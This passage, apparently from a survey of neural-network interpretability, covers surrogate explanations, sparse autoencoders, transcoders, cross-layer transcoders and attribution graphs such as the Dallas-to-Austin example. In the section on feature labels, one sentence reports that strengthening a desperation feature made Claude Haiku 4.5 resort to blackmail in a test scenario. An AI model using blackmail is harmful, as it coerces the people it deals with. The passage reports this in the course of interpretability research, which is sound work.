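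The choice of neighbourhood can change the explanation. Say a model scores how positive a review is, and gives "not bad" 0.9, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.5 and an empty text 0.5. If all four texts count equally, the best weighted sum gives "not" a weight of 0.4 and "bad" a weight of 0. If the empty text counts for almost nothing because it is furthest from the original, "not bad", the weights become about 0.8 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". So "bad" is irrelevant in one explanation and positive in the other, and neither shows that "bad" is negative unless "not" precedes it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful weighted sum may exist when the target is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that random sampling adds further uncertainty, since two runs draw different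 altered texts.

### Theories built from activations

All these surrogates describe the target network in terms of its inputs, whereas *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms of concepts detected in its activations. The study used XTRAINS, a set of 500,000 artificial pictures of trains, which *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (2020) presents with logical definitions of different kinds of train. Three image classifiers each learned to recognise one type of train. Type A, for instance, covers "war trains" (those with a reinforced car and a passenger car) and "empty trains".

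Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a seminar review of the work, sets out the procedure. The researchers took 800 pictures labelled with 11 concepts, such as "empty train" and "has a long wagon". For each concept, they trained a small mapping network to detect it from the classifier's activations, and they dropped any concept detected with less than 90% accuracy. They then ran the classifier and the mapping networks on 3,000 pictures. A program called DL-Learner searched for a short logical definition of the classifier's answer in terms of the detected concepts. For the first classifier it found

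TypeA ≡ WarTrain or EmptyTrain,

which matches the definition in the dataset.

In *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that the theories agreed with the three classifiers on 99.72%, 98.71% and 99.33% of pictures. When the theories used only lower-level concepts about individual wagons, agreement was 94.55%, 97.50% and 98.16%. With five concepts chosen at random, average agreement fell to 72.6%, so the method depends on someone choosing suitable concepts beforehand.

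Another experiment tested whether the activations added anything. The researchers put four traffic signals in each picture, two at the top and two at the bottom, and arranged that a top signal was on exactly when a bottom one was. They trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on, which a network could do by looking at either pair. When the researchers induced theories from the dataset's own labels, they got "a bottom signal is on" for all 50 networks. When they used concepts detected in the activations, 42% of the theories mentioned only the bottom signals, 22% only the top ones, and 36% other combinations. A surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs would therefore have given the same explanation for every network, whichever signals the network used.

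But the mapping networks are probes, and can detect information that the classifier doesn't use. The fidelity scores can't rule this out because they compare only final answers. A more direct test would be to show each network pictures in which only the top signals are on. Fulde doubts that the method will work as well outside artificial pictures, because concepts will be harder to detect, and expects labelling to become impractical for networks that recognise thousands of things. Fulde also objects that Leite and colleagues give no way to choose which activations to feed to a mapping network, but they do describe a method from earlier work, which reduced the input of the "war train" detector from 10,480 activations to 4 without losing accuracy.

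Other researchers avoid the need for labelled concepts by working with the network's own units. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues look for patterns of on (above zero) and off neurons that guarantee a particular answer. In their small example, the first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Whenever the first neuron is on and the second is off, the network outputs class 1. An automated solver can prove such a rule for every input that fits the pattern, though there may be very few such inputs.

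In *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, McMillan (2020) gives up proof to get shorter explanations. For images that a network classified as 7, about three conditions on a layer of 4,732 units were enough to predict that answer with 98% precision. Each explanation applied to only about 12% of the images classified as 7, so different images of sevens needed different explanations. It is still unclear whether the network depends on the units in these conditions or whether they are only correlated with the units it uses.

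A correct concept may still leave out information a user needs. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind identified the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that cause the response.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explainer that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, so they can't trust the black box either. When something goes wrong, they have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Rudin would call most such explanations "summaries of predictions" and have people use readable models from the start. The COMPAS program takes more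 than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well.

The 10% is a manageable problem because a user can run both models on the case at hand and discard the explanation if their answers differ. This check doesn't help when the models give the same answer for different reasons, as with the cows and camels, so Rudin's stronger point is that a surrogate may use different features from the model it explains. Also, an explanation doesn't have to be wrong for some inputs. Each of Gopinath and colleagues' proven rules is correct for every input it covers and doesn't apply to the rest.

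Several philosophers reply that science relies on models that are strictly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that scientists introduce deliberate distortions, called idealisations, and proposes distinguishing them from deceptive explanations. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that LIME works much like an idealised scientific model and can provide understanding in the same way. But a physicist who ignores friction knows what the model omits and roughly when that matters. Someone who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know this, unless the explanation comes with an estimate of its error and the range of inputs it covers.

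*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that Rudin's alternative is also imperfect, because a readable model simplifies the world, just as a surrogate simplifies another model. This is true, but a surrogate for COMPAS can also be wrong about how COMPAS reached its score. If a court uses the three-rule model instead, the rules may predict badly, but they are exactly how that model reached its score.

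*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that explanations fitted afterwards can support a weak kind of understanding, in which a person grasps connections in a domain that may be only statistical. On this view, a TREPAN tree can help a doctor understand which patients a network will label as ill without explaining why the network does so.

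Whether Rudin's alternative is available depends on the task. Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the data consist of meaningful features, but accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Frosst and Hinton's best trees were about 2 percentage points less accurate than their networks on digits and 15 points less accurate on letters. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) follows Rudin's approach for planning bridge maintenance. It trains a soft tree directly on the planning task, then makes the soft branches definite and prunes the unnecessary ones. The final tree makes the decisions itself, so no surrogate is needed. If other network layers process the inputs before they reach the tree, those layers still need explaining.

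### Surrogates for transformers

Recent work has extracted both trees and automata from transformers, on narrow tasks. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, a relative of TREPAN, and uses it to study gender bias in language models based on BERT, an early Google transformer. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Given enough random examples, the tree will, with high probability, disagree with the classifier on no more than a chosen share of similar inputs. TREPAC thus guarantees a level of fidelity rather than only measuring it, but the guarantee applies only to classifiers with two possible answers and does not cover how they reach those answers.

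Extracting an automaton from a transformer is difficult because a transformer has no single state that it updates after each symbol. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) criticises this work for extracting the automaton from a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer. The automaton therefore describes the recurrent network, which may differ from the transformer. The Moore-machine paper instead queries the transformer directly. It argues that this is possible because a transformer that correctly recognises a language an automaton can describe must in effect keep track of the automaton's state.

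Neither method comes close to reproducing a general language model, which chooses among many thousands of possible tokens after any text. No tree or automaton small enough to read is likely to match that. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, judge that progress in understanding even simple networks has been limited.

Access to a network's internals can make a surrogate easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that converts a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The fastest known methods that use only data or queries take longer. The algorithm assumes that the network's activations encode the tree's intermediate steps as directions. If they do, a researcher can look for those directions first and then build the tree from them.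 Replacement models go further by imitating the network's layers, not only its final answers.

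## Sparse features and replacement layers

The decision trees in the previous section use variables that already have names, such as a patient's age. A language model's activations have no such labels, and because of superposition a single neuron rarely represents a single concept. Researchers therefore have to learn the units of an explanation from the activations before they can describe what a layer does. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features.

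### Learning a dictionary

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list z with one strength for each feature:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

Here f is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over many activations, as

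‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, and a larger λ favors a smaller sum at the expense of more error. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, or 32 for every number in the activation.

For example, a layer might have two neurons and a dictionary of three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and zero biases. The strengths (3, 4, 0), which use the first two features, and (0, 0, 5), which use only the third, both rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly. The error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is 7λ for the first list and 5λ for the second, so the second has the lower loss.

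The encoder has to find that answer in a single step. If its weights are the three directions, it computes 3, 4 and 5. A ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8), which is twice the input. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. With k = 1, it keeps the 5 and returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Another variant uses JumpReLU, a function that sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

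The loss doesn't measure whether the SAE's features match the network's. If this layer contained two separate features, with strengths 3 and 4, the SAE would merge them into one feature that the network doesn't have, and its reconstruction would still be perfect.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by making artificial activations from a known dictionary of 3,200 features, each a random direction. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the features. They trained four kinds of SAE and gave each one the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them closely matched only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four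 SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Earlier toy studies had reported better recovery, but Korznikov and colleagues note that those studies typically used dictionaries only about twice the size of the layer. The artificial features in their own experiment were independent of one another and pointed in random directions, which may make them harder or easier to recover than a real network's features. Still, the experiment shows that an FVE of 0.7 can't be taken as a sign that an SAE has found most of a network's features.

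### Labels

A trained SAE provides a direction for each feature but no label. To label a feature, researchers run the target model on a large collection of text, gather the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300 with one of Meta's Llama models, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

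A language model also checks the labels. In one test, called detection, it reads a label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it reads passages with certain words marked and judges whether the feature was active on those words. A label scores well if these predictions are accurate.

Both tests concern when a feature is active, but a feature can be active without affecting the answer. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a bulletin of preliminary results from the AI company's interpretability team, gives an example. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, two features were active on the word "green". They were most active on similar passages and promoted similar output words, so they would get nearly the same label. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other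 had no effect. The label "green" predicts when this second feature is active but misdescribes its function, which is to feed later features that deal with colour codes in web pages. When the team asked for the hex code of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

The team then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be the one that did. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Claude scored 0.457 when given only the top passages. Adding the output words that each feature promotes barely helped. Adding the later features that each candidate feeds improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable, though ten groups are a small sample.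 Picking the wrong feature could matter for safety. Among several features about desperation, strengthening one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refuses to go along with. The others had no such effect, and most seemed to concern talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

The number of features is also a problem, because an SAE works on one token at a time and even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's top feature concerned wrong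 answers to number puzzles. A language model judge rated the averaged features the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words.

### Features in untrained networks

If labelled features describe what a network has learned, they should disappear when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model, on the same model before training, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each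 token.

Labels for features of the random networks scored about as well as labels for features of the trained networks, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Only the noise control scored roughly at chance.

A random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "span" or for a full stop. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. They also suggest that random layers preserve or even sharpen sparse structure already present in the text.

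Several readers in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, pointed out that a feature active on one word is the easiest kind to label, because "active on this word" is a complete and testable description. A dictionary full of trivial features can therefore get a high average label score. One reply cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment with a one-layer network, in which the random version also had single-word features but its other features made little sense. This is a fair defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may capture more in trained networks. They object to using average label scores as proof of it.

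Later work supports both sides. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) repeated the control on a transformer for particle physics and again found that standard SAE measures didn't separate the trained network from the random one, though other measures do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a random GPT-2 also got high label scores but didn't reappear when researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured how unevenly a dictionary's directions are arranged. This measure distinguished a trained model from its random copy in all ten layers tested, though on only one pair of models.

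Korznikov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with a trained network and partly random SAEs. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder in another, and in a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

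The third version is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can do this and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, so the SAE has plenty of room to learn. Even so, the scores should have shown a clearer benefit from unrestricted learning.

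### Transcoders

Even a correct dictionary describes only what a layer holds at one point. Explaining an answer also requires knowing how the features at one point produce those at the next, and MLP layers make this hard to determine. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Its effect on a later feature depends on all of those neurons, and therefore on the rest of the input.

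Their solution is the transcoder, which looks like an SAE but has a different target. An SAE receives an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder receives the MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output m:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The loss is a sparsity penalty plus the squared difference between m̂ and m. The trained transcoder can replace the MLP. Each feature then contributes its strength times a fixed direction to the layer's output, with no neurons in between.

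This doesn't seem to make the features worse. *DifFRACT* trained matching SAEs and transcoders at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1, separately for its text and image streams. With the same number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more so in all six comparisons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, so the sparse features don't have to model the simplest part of the computation. It reports that the resulting features are easier to interpret than SAE features for the same loss in the language model's performance.

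However, transcoders introduce a new risk, because a transcoder is a theory of how a layer computes and can produce the right outputs by the wrong method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) contrasts this with an SAE, which is a valid description of an activation as long as its features are understandable and add up to the right values.

Olah demonstrates this with a layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly those features. Olah then made copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), 5% of the training data. On p, the correct method needs three active features, one for each 1. A single feature that detects p and outputs p incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and the transcoder learned one. The layer computes its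 output for p the same way as for any other list, so the transcoder had memorised a list that the layer had not. The effect was stronger when p appeared more often and when the sparsity penalty was heavier.

The memorised feature also misrepresents how the outputs depend on the inputs. In the real layer, the first output depends only on the first input, but in the transcoder it also depends on the second and third. Olah therefore suggests penalising differences between the transcoder and the layer in how their outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy problem, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match these responses perfectly, because overlapping features blur them.

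### Features that write to several layers

Transcoders for neighbouring layers often learn the same feature again and again, which clutters any explanation that uses them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

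m̂(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) z(1) + W(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ).

Here z(1) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and W(1→ℓ) holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. A feature in layer 1 of a 16-layer model has 16 such directions. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together to minimise the total squared error plus a penalty. Each active feature adds

λ · tanh(c × length of its output directions × its strength)

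to the loss, where the length is that of all its output directions joined into one long list, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates a count of active features. Their largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing every MLP with its CLT prediction, while leaving attention alone, gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The test was hard because they had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That study didn't select for uncertain tokens in the same way, so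 the two figures aren't comparable. It concludes from the high agreement that a faulty replacement can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in the small model. But agreement on outputs can't rule out a faulty replacement, as the example of the cows and camels showed.

### Error terms

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds error terms to correct the CLT's predictions. If an MLP outputs (2, 1) and the CLT predicts (1.8, 1.1), the error term is (0.2, −0.1). They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

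The match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because a CLT that predicted nothing would match equally well if the error terms supplied everything. To judge the explanation, researchers need to measure how much the error terms contribute and test whether changing a feature has the same effect in both models.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and reports how large the errors are. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, the explained variance was about 0.7 to 0.8, the replacement score was 0.8 and the graph completeness was 0.95. The last two scores are computed from a graph that traces influence from the prompt to the answer. Completeness is the share of influence arriving at each point that comes from features or input tokens rather than error terms, averaged with more weight on important points. The replacement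 score is stricter because it is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through any error term. If errors contribute 5% of the influence at each step, about 81% (0.95⁴) of the influence along a four-step route avoids them. Neither score measures how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original.

The Llama CLT has 65,536 features for each of 16 layers, or about a million altogether. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and the stored activations took about 4 terabytes after compression. Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly, but this was unstable, so they used reconstruction error as a substitute.

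Errors matter more in the image generator. For a typical feature in the image stream, *DifFRACT* traces 46% of the input to earlier features and 30% to error terms, which include parts of the graph that it had cut short. An explanation of something in the picture therefore leaves nearly a third of the cause unidentified. For features in the text stream, earlier features account for 84% of the input.

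Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their image classifier without adding the errors back. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. Without any replacement, the accuracy is 61.65%.

| MLPs replaced | Positions in the image | Separate transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | Summary position only | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| Last 5 | All | 61.10% | 62.08% |
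| All 12 | All | 53.89% | 51.12% |

The strong result in the first row is for a partial replacement, since the summary position gathers its information from the rest of the image, where the original MLPs were still running. The last row tests a full replacement, and there the CLT did slightly worse than separate transcoders. Replacing the early layers caused most of the drop in performance. The middle of the network was hardest to reconstruct, with an explained variance of about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9, compared with at least 0.96 in the first and last layers.

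CLT features are also hard to test by removing them one at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B made any difference. The study attributes this to redundancy among the features.

### When several steps become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which began as a short research project in 2025, argues that the ability to write to later layers makes CLTs skip steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to check whether a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has a neuron for each way in which a pair can differ. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, and 0 otherwise. If e, f, g and h are the outputs of these four neurons, the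 second layer computes

ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

They trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced these outputs. Four responded to the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and the other four each responded to a pair that didn't differ. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Separate transcoders for the two layers were just as accurate and kept the second step. Blocking the signal from the first layer to the second destroys the answer in the original network, but the CLT's account contains no such signal.

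Olah had suggested that a transcoder must use a method similar to the target's because it has to match the target's state after every layer. Two sorting programs, for example, would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step. The toy CLT matched the output of every layer, but it could produce the second output without using the first.

The penalty encourages this. Suppose a feature with strength 1 writes a direction of length 1 to its own layer, and c is 1. Its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76. If it also writes a direction of length 1 to the next layer, the two directions joined together have length √2, and the penalty rises to tanh(1.41) = 0.89. This adds only 0.13, whereas a separate feature in the next layer would add 0.76, so training favours using the existing feature whenever it can predict the later output well enough.

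The researchers found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while the contributions from separate transcoders accumulated steadily with depth. The same bias could affect the vision results, where Chatzoudis and colleagues infer from their CLT that the summary position draws on many earlier layers. A CLT that skipped steps could produce the same pattern.

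The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The CLT suggested that the model had memorised the text. The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs and for forms of "sell". The verb features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and in none of 20 others. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The CLT's account had no equivalent features.

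One reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function correctly, and asked whether the missing step matters. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea but hadn't tried it. They also acknowledged that lookup tables may be impractical for anything much larger than 16 inputs, which would push a CLT towards the real steps.

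Their preferred remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's output directions separately and add the lengths, instead of joining the directions first. A reader who tried this on the Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be partly why. In the example above, the summed length is 2 and the penalty is tanh(2) = 0.96, so the second direction adds 0.20, still far less than a new feature would add. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow short jumps.

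The evidence from Gemma is only suggestive because nobody knows how the model completes the licence. The researchers accept that it may have memorised the text, in which case the CLT would be right and the separate transcoders would have added steps that the model doesn't take. The steering experiments count against this, since they changed the original model's output in the way expected from the verb features. But they show only that the model responds when someone pushes its activations in that direction, and it might complete the licence in another way without steering.

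## Attribution graphs for single answers

A replacement model may have millions of features, but usually only one or two hundred are active on any one token. To explain an answer, a researcher needs to know which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. An attribution graph records this for one prompt and one next token. Its nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and the weight of each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure for building these graphs with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but it also works with separate transcoders for each layer or with the model's own neurons.

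### Building a graph

The researcher runs the target model on the prompt and saves its attention patterns, normalisation factors and the output of every MLP. They then build the local replacement model described in the previous section. The error terms are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026), so the replacement model matches the original only on this prompt.

Attention and normalisation stay frozen at their saved values. Normally, doubling a feature's strength might change which tokens an attention head attends to or how much normalisation shrinks the residual stream, so no fixed number could describe the feature's effect on a later one. With both frozen and the MLPs removed, each feature affects later ones only through multiplication by constants and addition.

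The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ × Σ_ℓ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ → t) eₜ.

Here aₛ is the strength of the source, dₛ(ℓ) is the direction it writes to layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder direction, which determines what the target responds to. The Jacobian matrix J describes how a change in the stream at the source's position and layer ℓ alters the stream that reaches the target through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. With separate transcoders, there is only one such layer.

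For example, suppose the stream holds two numbers, and a "Texas" feature at the last token has encoder direction (1, 2). Four nodes have edges to it. One is a "Dallas" feature at an earlier token, whose output arrives through an attention head with a frozen weight of 0.5. The other three write directly to the stream at the last token.

| Source | Strength | Direction | Factor on the way | Edge to "Texas" |
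|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 4 |
| "State" feature | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| "Country" feature | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −2 |
| Error term | 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 1 |

The "Dallas" edge is 4 × 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 4. The four edges add up to 6. Adding the vectors first gives the same result, since the stream at the last token is (5.2, 0.4) and its dot product with (1, 2) is 6. A feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and if that sum exceeds the feature's threshold, it is also the feature's strength. Without the "Dallas" feature, the input to "Texas" would be 2. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past one.

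To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A is the table of shares and each further power covers paths one step longer. If "Texas" supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" by this route is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

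Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. For a prompt that called for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavy pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. These scores count the pruned nodes as errors.

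A person then merges related features into groups called supernodes. One of the acronym prompts named a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three became one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work.

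### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from similar sentences in training.

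In the graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" promoted a group labelled "say a capital", which was active when the model was about to name one. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promoted "say Austin", which raised the score of the right answer. Some influence also bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have used both routes at once. CLTs tend to merge steps, as the previous section explained, so this bias is unlikely to have created the Texas step.

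Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in turn by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

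In one test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

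### What the swap tests

The graph describes only the local replacement model, but Lindsey and colleagues carried out the swap in Haiku itself, so the swap tests Haiku. The CLT supplied the directions to add and remove, and Haiku's later layers turned the edited activations into an answer. If Haiku had only memorised "Austin" as the ending of such sentences, there would be little reason to expect the edit to produce the capital of California.

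The swap shows that Haiku can use a state to find a capital, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The suppression experiments test this more directly, but like the swap, they push features to unnatural values, which risks activating hidden circuits, as described earlier. In another experiment, on antonyms, the researchers had to inject features at six times their natural strength to change the answer.

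Some of the apparent agreement is also automatic. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers to edit and hold the MLP outputs in that range at their edited values. Within the range, direct effects on other features must agree with the graph, regardless of how Haiku would have responded. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. They also keep attention patterns fixed, so the tests don't show how an edit would have changed attention.

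More systematic tests give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked all the pairs in the same order. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about nearby steps than about a long chain, unless someone has tested the chain as a whole.

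### Addition and rhyme

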